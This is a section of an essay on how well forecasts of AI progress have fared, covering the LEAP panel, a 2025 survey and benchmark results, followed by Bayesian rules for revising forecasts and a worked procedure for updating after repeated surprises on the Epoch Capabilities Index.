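### Why Todd's list leans one way

Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he is grading his own forecasts as well as his fellow panellists'. He had also argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that nearly everyone expected too little supports his side of that dispute. But he reports his own failures, including two forecasts that were much too low, and he thinks his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. The scores he cites are mostly public, but his choice of questions is harder to check because he discusses only a few of the many LEAP has asked.

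The larger problem is that only one of the five questions in the table, the one about work tasks, had reached its deadline when Todd wrote. When forecasters predict the best score by December, a high score in July can prove a forecast too low, but no score in July can prove it too high. Grading questions before their deadlines therefore reveals the underestimates first. The forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low, but the proportion of LEAP forecasts that were too low can't be known until the remaining questions reach their deadlines.

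Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores rise on a hard test. If a model's odds of solving a problem triple each year, a score that starts at 2% rises to 6%, 16%, 36%, 62% and 83% over the next five years. The first year's gain is four points and the fourth year's is 27, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout. Someone who extends the first year's gain in a straight line would expect 22% after five years.

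Another LEAP forecast may soon prove wrong. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on this forecasting test by 2028. The institute, which runs the test, now reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems have probably matched that score and that one has moved ahead on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human score dates from 2024 and that the AI systems are answering different questions, with a statistical adjustment for the difference. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. The forecast was also about beating the superforecasters, not matching them, so it remains open.

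### A survey that was nearly right

Not every group expected too little. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains, 421 people answered a survey about where AI would be at the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

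| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

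Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly right when it had the OSWorld result at 66.3%. The corrected figure makes the OSWorld forecast look worse. After the correction, two of the five benchmark forecasts were more than ten points too low and one was seven points too high, which is still a much better record than LEAP's.

On FrontierMath, these respondents forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, most LEAP panellists expected less than 32% for the end of *2026*. The survey's respondents followed AI closely and leaned towards fast progress, so they had more reason than most to expect rapid gains on a new and difficult test. But the same leaning could also make forecasts too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, about 25 points above the result. OpenAI announced o3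 while the survey was open, and the model's score of 24%, up from 2%, may have made another large jump seem likely.

On Cybench, some respondents wrongly expected companies to hide high scores, because they thought a model that is good at hacking would invite scrutiny. Respondents were also too doubtful about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI raised its own rating of that danger from medium to high during 2025, which they had given a 30% chance.

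Their worst miss was revenue, which they underestimated despite being some of the most optimistic people anyone has surveyed about AI. The survey listed a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was far too low.

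Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's outcomes about as well as those who expected them later. This matches the 2022 tournament's finding that accuracy on short-term questions is weak evidence of who is right on long-term ones.

### Unsolved mathematics

OpenAI says one of its models has solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for such a result was 2054. If they had thought a solution equally likely in each year the problem remained open, they would have given about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts in August and September 2025 on whether AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance, according to *The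 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Under the same assumption of equal yearly odds, that is about 6% a year.

If the solution holds, the 60% forecast will earn a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score would not reflect that the event came about fourteen years before the forecast's deadline. The AI Impacts respondents gave a date, which would be off by 28 years.

But the Navier–Stokes solution has not yet been validated, and whether AI's results on less famous open problems count against the 2054 date depends on how famous a problem has to be. Ajeya Cotra had a similar difficulty with her own forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that the summer's news of dozens of new theorems convinced her the prediction had clearly failed, but that she found the case more ambiguous when she looked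 into it. The 2054 forecast is very likely wrong by a large margin, but nobody can confirm that yet.

### Which questions people missed

Sorting the results by subject gives a clearer pattern than sorting them by contest:

| Subject | More than forecast | About right | Less than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI ability | MATH and MMLU (Hypermind 2022, tournament), QuALITY, Olympiad gold, LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath (LEAP) | RE-Bench, FrontierMath (2025 survey), MATH and MMLU (Steinhardt and Metaculus, 2023) | SWE-bench Verified, adversarial CIFAR-10, FrontierMath (Metaculus) |
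| AI companies' revenue | LEAP, 2025 survey | | |
| Use and social effects | AI-assisted work, slightly | GDP and employment | Public concern |
| Green technology | | | Hydrogen costs, air capture |

The largest errors in forecasting AI ability were mostly on mathematics and programming tests where the best models scored below 10% when the organisers chose the tests. Forecasters tended to treat a low score as a sign that the test would stay hard for models. SWE-bench Verified was an exception. Models could already solve more than half of it, and forecasters expected scores to rise quickly to near the maximum, as they usually do, but scores levelled off before then.

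Both groups that forecast AI revenue underestimated it, which doesn't fit the theory that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how much people will use it. High revenue doesn't prove that customers are more productive, though, and the forecasts of little change in GDP have held up so far.

There is also less independent evidence than the table suggests. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, FrontierMath appears three times, and the same few advances moved many of the scores. At least one forecaster took part in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament, and participants read one another's reasoning. The fifteen or so AI results listed would therefore count as closer to four or five separate tests, all from a five-year period of unusually fast progress. The same forecasters might have overestimated progress in a contest held during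 a lull.

The 2022 tournament still has 134 open questions, and the next large group resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the domain experts gave it 9%.

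## What rational revision requires, and what people do

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters revised their MATH forecasts in the right direction but not far enough, which is easy to see afterwards. People can use probability theory to judge a revision at the time, by relating its size to the strength of the evidence. The theory also limits how they can reasonably expect their own views to change.

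### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A forecaster takes the odds they gave before seeing the evidence and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company will release a new model this month. The company then announces a press event. The forecaster thinks the company would announce one 60% of the time if a release were coming and 15% of the time otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 1 to 1, or 50%. If the company announced press events just as often without a release, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast should stay at 20%.

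Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds of p are log(p/(1−p)), and each independent piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In the example, −1.39 + 1.39 = 0, and log odds of 0 are a probability of 50%. Two newspaper reports of the same press event are not independent, so the forecaster should add that evidence only once.

### Today's forecast and tomorrow's

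The forecaster could have worked out both possible revisions in advance. The chance of an announcement was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 24%. With an announcement the forecast rises to 50%, and without one it falls to 0.08/0.76, or 10.5%. Weighting each by its chance gives:

0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 10.5% = 20%

That is the forecast the person started with, and the same thing happens with any evidence. For each possible piece of evidence E, the chance of seeing E times the probability of the claim given E is the chance that both are true. Adding up these products counts every way the claim can be true exactly once:

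P(claim) = sum over all E of P(E) × P(claim given E)

Today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Anyone who expects, on average, to be more confident next month should be more confident already.

The rule also limits how likely a large change can be. Suppose a forecaster at probability p sees a chance r that their forecast will one day reach q or higher. If they trust their future forecasts, the event should happen in at least a share q of those cases. These cases alone give the event a probability of at least r × q, and this cannot be more than p, so:

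r ≤ p/q

Someone who gives an event a 1% chance should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%. Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025, so they should have seen at most a 4.6% chance of ever raising that to 50%. The same limit applies to falling estimates, so someone who is 99% sure should see at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 90%.

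### Carlsmith's revision of his own forecast

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He also estimated a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, making the chance of catastrophe about 8% if it did. His numbers implied that if he met machines that could outthink people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would still be about 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate, a change he should have considered less than 50% likely.

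Carlsmith thought he had accepted the argument in the abstract without imagining what such machines would be like. In 2023 he illustrated the mistake with GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". Someone thinking about this from a distance might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. But if actually using such a model would raise that person's estimate to 50%, the right figure today is:

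0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The bound is especially strict for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith considered a sceptic who puts the risk at one in five million. This person should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of their estimate ever reaching 1%. If they suspect an impressive new model would raise it to 1%, and think such a model is fairly likely, their present estimate is far too low. Someone who doubts AI progress can do the same exercise by asking how likely they think it is that a model will do their own job well for a month, and what they would believe if it did.

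This rule only works for people who trust their future judgement. A nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem more likely after takeoff has no reason to raise the estimate beforehand. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more evidence. Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, rejects the rule itself. According to *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical reply, he argues that people can rationally predict which way their beliefs will change, and applies this to political polarisation.

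Carlsmith also warned against keeping an old estimate just to stay consistent. Someone who once put a probability at one in a million and now puts it at 20% probably hasn't seen enough evidence to justify that large a change. More likely, the first estimate was careless, and the best response is to admit it.

### When a forecast should drift

The expected-probability rule requires the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probability, to equal today's forecast, but a rise need not be as likely as a fall. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the forecast that it will happen within five years starts at 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. After a year without the event, four years are left, and the forecast falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

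| Years without the event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 0% |

The forecaster starts at 41% and is 90% sure that next year's forecast will be lower, at 34%. Yet 41% is not too high, because there is a 10% chance that the event will happen and the forecast will jump to 100%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 34% ≈ 41%.

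Forecasts can drift without a deadline too. People who think something is 80% likely should usually expect the next piece of evidence to support their view. They might see a 75% chance that their forecast will rise to 85% and a 25% chance that it will fall to 65%, so the expected forecast is still 80%.

A person can even expect to become more worried about something they think will turn out well. Carlsmith gives an example, suggested by Katja Grace, of a traveller on a river who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is deadly. The risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The traveller will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and the risk will then be 10%. In the same way, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless may expect their concern to grow as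 it approaches.

### Drift as a sign of slow updating

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has mocked people who revise their beliefs slowly in predictable directions. He also wondered whether Metaculus would do better if its users predicted what its forecast would be three years later. If he meant that rational forecasts never drift predictably, the deadline example shows he was wrong.

But drift can still be evidence of slow updating. Suppose slow forecasters are twice as likely to drift as good ones, and we start out thinking a forecaster is equally likely to be slow or good. By Bayes' rule, seeing drift raises the probability that the forecaster is slow from 50% to 67%. The factor of two is an assumption, and it should be smaller for questions with deadlines, because good forecasters also drift on those.

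A record of many questions can distinguish the two explanations. If forecasters keep revising in the right direction but not far enough, events they put at 80% after several revisions will happen more often than that, and events they put at 20% will happen less often. A single forecast that rose from 40% to 80% before the event happened fits either explanation.

For the same reason, a person whose views the consensus keeps moving towards is not necessarily a better forecaster. Suppose a crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, while one person says 99% every time. Nine of the events happen, and the crowd's forecast for each of them rises towards 100% beforehand, so the bolder person seems to have known first. But their Brier score is 0.098, worse than the 0.090 for the crowd's first forecasts, because they lost more on the tenth event than they gained on the other nine.

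### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a way to test forecasts without deciding what each piece of news should have meant. They measure two things:

- uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%
- movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast

If someone follows Bayes' rule from a sound starting point, the expected movement in their forecast equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty. Suppose the forecast moves from p to p′. The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero because the expected value of p′ is p.

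Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two tosses of a fair coin and forecasting two heads. If the first toss is heads and the second tails, the forecast goes from 25% to 50% to 0%. The movement is:

(0.50 − 0.25)² + (0 − 0.50)² = 0.3125

The initial uncertainty was only 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the forecast moved two thirds more than expected, although the person made no mistake. The four possible results show why:

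| Tosses | Forecast of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 |

A single path can also have very little movement. In the five-year example, the initial uncertainty is 0.242. If nothing happens for five years, the forecast falls to zero in small steps, with a total movement of only 0.034, about a seventh of the expected amount. This has a 59% chance of happening, and the forecaster has again done nothing wrong. The less likely cases, in which the event happens and the forecast jumps, bring the average up to 0.242.

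A single path of forecasts has to move a lot before it looks suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin's numerical work suggests that a rational person who starts at 50% has at most about a 5% chance of total movement above 1.31, equivalent to about 15 swings of 30 percentage points. There is no similar limit for moving too little. Someone whose forecast of an AI milestone has hardly changed in five years may be ignoring the evidence, but the lack of movement on that one question cannot prove it.

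In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa uses the same principle to estimate how often people should change their probability that AI will destroy humanity. A one-point change contributes 0.0001 to movement, so a forecast that starts at 50% and moves only in one-point steps would take 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty, or nearly five a week over ten years.

A critic replied that the answer depends on how evidence arrives. If a 50% risk is spread evenly over ten years and the only evidence is whether disaster has happened, the typical weekly change is 0.1 percentage points. If the forecast moves in ten-point steps, 25 steps are enough. Kwa and the critic agreed that frequent small changes are often reasonable, but that nobody should aim for a set number.

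The movement test is much more informative when applied to many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so this appears to be a stable habit. Prices on Betfair, a large sports betting exchange, came much closer to the rule after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid fluctuations.

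### Too little from strong evidence, too much from weak

Older laboratory research found the opposite error. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) recounts that in 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described people as conservative, because they revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough.

Researchers often study this with coloured chips. Suppose one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The likelihood ratio in favour of the mostly red bag is (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so its probability is 97%. A person who says 75% has treated a likelihood ratio of 30 as if it were 3.

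Outside the laboratory, some conservatism is sensible because sources can be unreliable. Suppose a report would appear 80% of the time if a claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely and trusted the source should move to 80%. But if there is an even chance that the source is worthless and would publish the report half the time whether or not the claim were true, the 80% and 20% become 65% and 35%, and the reader should move only to 65%.

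Conservatism in experiments may also depend on the strength of the evidence researchers choose. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that similar earlier experiments had barely studied weak evidence. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked which deck it had come from. They varied the mix of suits to make the card stronger or weaker evidence.

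When the suit in question made up more than about 60% of its deck, people revised too little. Below that level they revised too much, and they treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. Augenblick and colleagues think people can usually tell which way evidence points but have trouble judging its strength, so they fall back on a middling estimate. One version of their model is:

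perceived strength = k × (actual strength)^β

Strength here is the size of the change in log odds. The number k sets the overall level, and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, evidence that is four times as strong seems only twice as strong.

One weak item of news should barely change a forecast, but small errors in weighing such items add up. Suppose 20 independent items all favor the same conclusion, each by odds of 51 to 49. Together they should raise a person's probability for that conclusion from 50% to 69%. Someone who counted each item twice would reach 83%.

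To test the idea in a more natural setting, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at different points in a game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Sports betting and stock-option prices showed a similar pattern. In the options market, traders' implied forecasts moved too much when the outcome was months away, but not in the last two weeks.

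If people treat AI news the same way, they will overreact to a week of product announcements and underreact to a rare decisive result. None of these studies covered AI, and the model assumes that people notice the evidence and know which conclusion it supports. Someone who thinks a benchmark result is irrelevant, or who never hears about it, may not react at all.

Whether people underreact or overreact to evidence also depends on the question. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) reports experiments in which people underreacted when judging the underlying state but overreacted to the same kind of evidence when forecasting future outcomes. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) summarises research on economic and financial forecasts, where overreaction is more common, though underreaction is more common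 when the forecast is for the near future or when changes in the series tend to persist. A forecast of next year's score on a steadily rising index of AI ability meets both conditions, so underreaction would be the more likely error. This is an extrapolation from economic series, which behave differently from such an index in other ways.

### Frequent small revisions

Atanasov and colleagues studied how people revise forecasts when nobody knows the right probability. Their data came from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and collected more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The 515 people in their main analysis made, on average, two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points per revision. Superforecasters working in teams made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points per revision.

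In the main group, people who made frequent, small revisions were the most accurate. Their average Brier score was about 0.15, compared with about 0.22 for people who made large, infrequent revisions. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Re-entering an old forecast unchanged was weakly associated with lower accuracy.

About 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger revisions, and 25% with smaller ones. Atanasov and colleagues found this by recalculating everyone's last forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions worsened the scores by up to 4%, and revisions 20–30% larger improved them by about 0.3%. People who made small revisions did well mostly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction, so their success doesn't imply that forecasters should make smaller revisions. Those who revised often started no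 better than others but improved more as they learned.

Training helped with the first forecast. The tournament's organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to roughly an hour of training, which included finding base rates and combining sources. The training improved accuracy by around 8–10%. Trained people also made revisions that were 12% smaller, although the training did not tell them to make small changes. A forecaster who starts from a good base rate has less to correct.

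The simulation suggests that people revised slightly too little, but the movement test, which Atanasov and colleagues applied to the same forecasters, suggests that they moved too much. Both can be true because the simulation scored only last forecasts, and a person might swing back and forth in response to weak news but still not move far enough by the end. Augenblick and colleagues' findings on weak and strong evidence would predict this combination, though Atanasov and colleagues did not test that explanation.

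Geopolitical questions often develop gradually, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common. Minerva's jump on MATH was a large shift. A forecaster who revised by only five points in response, because good forecasters make small revisions, would have misapplied the finding.

### How AI forecasters have revised

LEAP has asked its panellists twice about AI's importance. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, they forecast where AI would rank on Nate Silver's scale of technologies in 2040. Credit cards are at Level 7 and electricity is at Level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers:

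| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over the nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than that. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so people in the 74% could still have changed their minds a good deal. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought Level 8 was the most likely result rose from 38% to 53%.

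Superforecasters revised their forecasts the most, but they also started lower than the experts. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The superforecasters may have been correcting the kind of underestimate they made in the 2022 tournament, or giving more weight to what AI experts were saying.

An average rise does not show that the first forecasts were irrational, since the news may have been better than panellists had reason to expect. The panellists also saw much of the same news, so their revisions are closer to one observation than to hundreds of independent ones. Downward revisions of more than a level are harder to explain. Some panellists may have reasoned differently the second time or forgotten their earlier answer, and such noise would also account for some of the large increases.

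Applying the movement test to forecasts of a quantity would require each person's full probability distribution at both dates, not just these averages, because the test compares movement with the reduction in variance.

Metaculus asks its users when AGI will arrive, and the median date has sometimes moved later while models were improving. This may be partly because time passed without AGI arriving. If AGI had a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median would always be about 6.6 years away, so each year without AGI would move the median date a year later. This is consistent with the expected-probability rule, which applies to the average arrival date and not to the median. The average starts at ten years away. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in the first year, and otherwise the average becomes eleven years from the start, so the expected value is still 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11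 = 10.

A change in the date is therefore easier to interpret alongside the time that has passed. If the median date moves six months later over a year, forecasters still think AGI is six months closer than it was a year earlier. If it moves a full year later, the expected wait has not shortened, which would be odd after a year in which progress was faster than they had forecast.

Metaculus users may also have overreacted to an earlier release and then corrected themselves, or more sceptical people may have joined. Some may have read the question's criteria more closely and decided that they were harder to meet than "AGI" suggests. The median date alone doesn't show which of these happened. Comparing the forecasts of people who answered both before and after the change would at least show whether individuals had changed their minds or the mix of forecasters had changed.

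## A procedure for revising a forecast after repeated surprises

Someone whose AI forecasts have been too low several times in a row has good reason to raise the next one. How much to raise it depends on why the earlier ones were too low and on how many separate surprises there were. Most of the examples here use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because it has risen in roughly straight lines, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

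### 1. Find the cause of the miss

Suppose the best score on the index is 150 and a forecaster expects it to rise by 8 points a year. A year later it is 166 instead of 158. The forecaster could explain the miss in at least five ways, which lead to very different forecasts for the following year:

| Cause of the miss | Next forecast |
|---|---|
| Noise: the true level is 158 and the reading was lucky | 158 + 8 = 166 |
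| One-off jump: the level rose but the rate did not | 166 + 8 = 174 |
| Faster rate: 16 points a year from now on | 166 + 16 = 182 |
| Wrong model: the yearly gain doubles each year | 166 + 32 = 198 |
| The index no longer tracks what the forecaster cares about | Any of these for the index, but little change for the real target |

Noise includes the accident of when companies release their models. On 8 November 2026 the best ECI score was 169, about 19 points higher than a year earlier. The next day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the year's gain became 24 points. If the comparison starts from Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, the gain is 21. (Epoch AI also changed its scoring method that autumn, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average.)

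Even a very high score may be luck if there are many chances to get one. A trend line that Epoch AI fitted before GPT-6 Astra came out put the best score in mid-November at 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range, and any one record has about a 5% chance of scoring that high or higher. But eight models set records between August 2025 and June 2026. If their deviations from the trend were independent, the chance of at least one scoring that high would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable's score "just one data point". Astra also scored above the line, though, which makes luck a somewhat weaker explanation.

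A one-off jump and a faster rate of progress look the same until after the first surprising year. In April 2026 Epoch AI tried to separate them by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of its four measures, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, which indicates both a jump and a faster rate. Several other curves did almost as well, and Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

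The diagnosis can also depend on which models the forecaster knows about. In his post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models of 2026 could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

Dates can help to identify a cause. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the start of faster growth in time horizons at February or March 2024 and checks possible explanations against that date. Training models on human ratings of their answers does not fit, because OpenAI was already doing it in 2022. Reasoning fits better, although the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out only in September 2024. A mismatch of a few months is not enough to rule out an explanation, because the date itself is uncertain.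 Epoch AI estimates that the same change in METR's data came in October 2024.

A forecaster can check whether a measure still tracks its target by comparing it with one built differently. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In that test, models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. But the speed-up may also be smaller on tasks like these, which companies have not focused on in their recent training. Someone forecasting the ECI itself can mostly ignore this possibility, but someone using the ECI to forecast research work should revise by less. Naam's workplace estimates are another reason for this caution.

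### 2. Weigh the old trend against the new one

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provides the best evidence that the ECI's rate changed. It identifies the 17 models that set a record among 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, then compares one straight line through those records with two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18).

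Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI penalised the two-line version for its extra flexibility. The two-line version still scored better, with a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. Someone who had given a break a 50% chance should therefore have raised that to about 85%. The two-line version also scored better in about 80% of 2,000 random resamplings of the data. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

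That analysis is about whether the rate changed, but a forecaster also has to judge whether the faster rate will last. Suppose someone gives even odds to 8 and 15 points a year, and so expects a gain of 11.5. Todd did roughly this in early 2025, when he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose the index then gains 16 points.

If the noise in a year's gain follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the likelihood ratio in favour of the faster trend is:

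exp( [(16 − 8)² − (16 − 15)²] / (2 × 4²) ) = e^(63/32) ≈ 7.2

Even odds become 7.2 to 1, or 88% on the faster trend. The expected gain for the following year is 0.88 × 15 + 0.12 × 8, or about 14.1 points. The forecaster has moved most of the way to the faster trend after one year, but the answer depends heavily on the noise:

| Assumed noise (points) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the faster trend | Expected gain next year |
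|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2,600 | over 99.9% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 33 | 97% | 14.8 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 88% | 14.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 71% | 12.9 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 62% | 12.3 |

The 4 is an assumption, though Epoch AI's prediction intervals suggest it is about right. They imply a standard deviation of roughly 2 points for the best score in November 2025 and 3 points for the best score a year later. If those errors are independent, the gain between the two dates has a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6.

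The 16-point gain must also be new information. Epoch AI used results up to December 2025 to estimate 15 points a year, so a similar gain in 2025 is unsurprising. Using that gain to test the faster trend counts it twice. Multiplying Epoch AI's 5.7 by 7.2 would turn even odds into 41 to 1, which would be far too confident if both numbers came partly from the same models. Gains in 2026 are a fair test of the 15-point trend, but a less fair test of Epoch AI's later estimate of 14 points a year for reasoning models, which already includes records up to June 2026.

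### 3. Extrapolate percentages as log odds

Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores as if every percentage point were the same size. On a log-odds scale, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%:

| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

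The scale suits benchmarks because of how scores relate to general ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page links each benchmark's scores to the index with a logistic curve, on which:

log odds of the score = a × (C − D)

As before, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. If C rises by a constant amount each year, the log odds also rise by a constant amount each year.

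Suppose the best score on a test rose from 10% to 20% in a year. A straight line through the percentages gives 30%, 40% and 50% for the next three years. In odds, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, and multiplying the odds by that factor each year gives 36%, 56% and 74%.

Costa found some support for the scale by comparing six models' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. In log odds, a one-unit difference between models on MMLU went with a difference of 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, so the harder test in effect lowered every model's score by a similar amount. In raw percentages, a one-point difference went with a difference of 1.31 points. This is mild evidence, because with six models the 0.98 could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.16, and MMLU-Pro tests somewhat different skills.

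Converting success rates to odds can also change which workplace tasks show the larger improvement. In OpenAI's figures for March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose by 23 percentage points on tasks of two to four hours and by 22 points on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones, so by this measure the agents improved more on the longer tasks.

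Extrapolating from scores very close to 0% or 100% is unreliable, since one more correct answer can change the log odds a lot. If guessing earns points on a test, scores need adjusting before they are converted to log odds. For example, a model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25%, so a score of 40% is a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect result and should be converted as 20%. Faulty questions can similarly put the highest achievable score below 100%.

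### 4. Count related misses as fewer

In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave all four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the evidence in favour of the experts would be the product of their probabilities divided by the product of the superforecasters':

(0.214 × 0.250 × 0.435 × 0.086) / (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) ≈ 65

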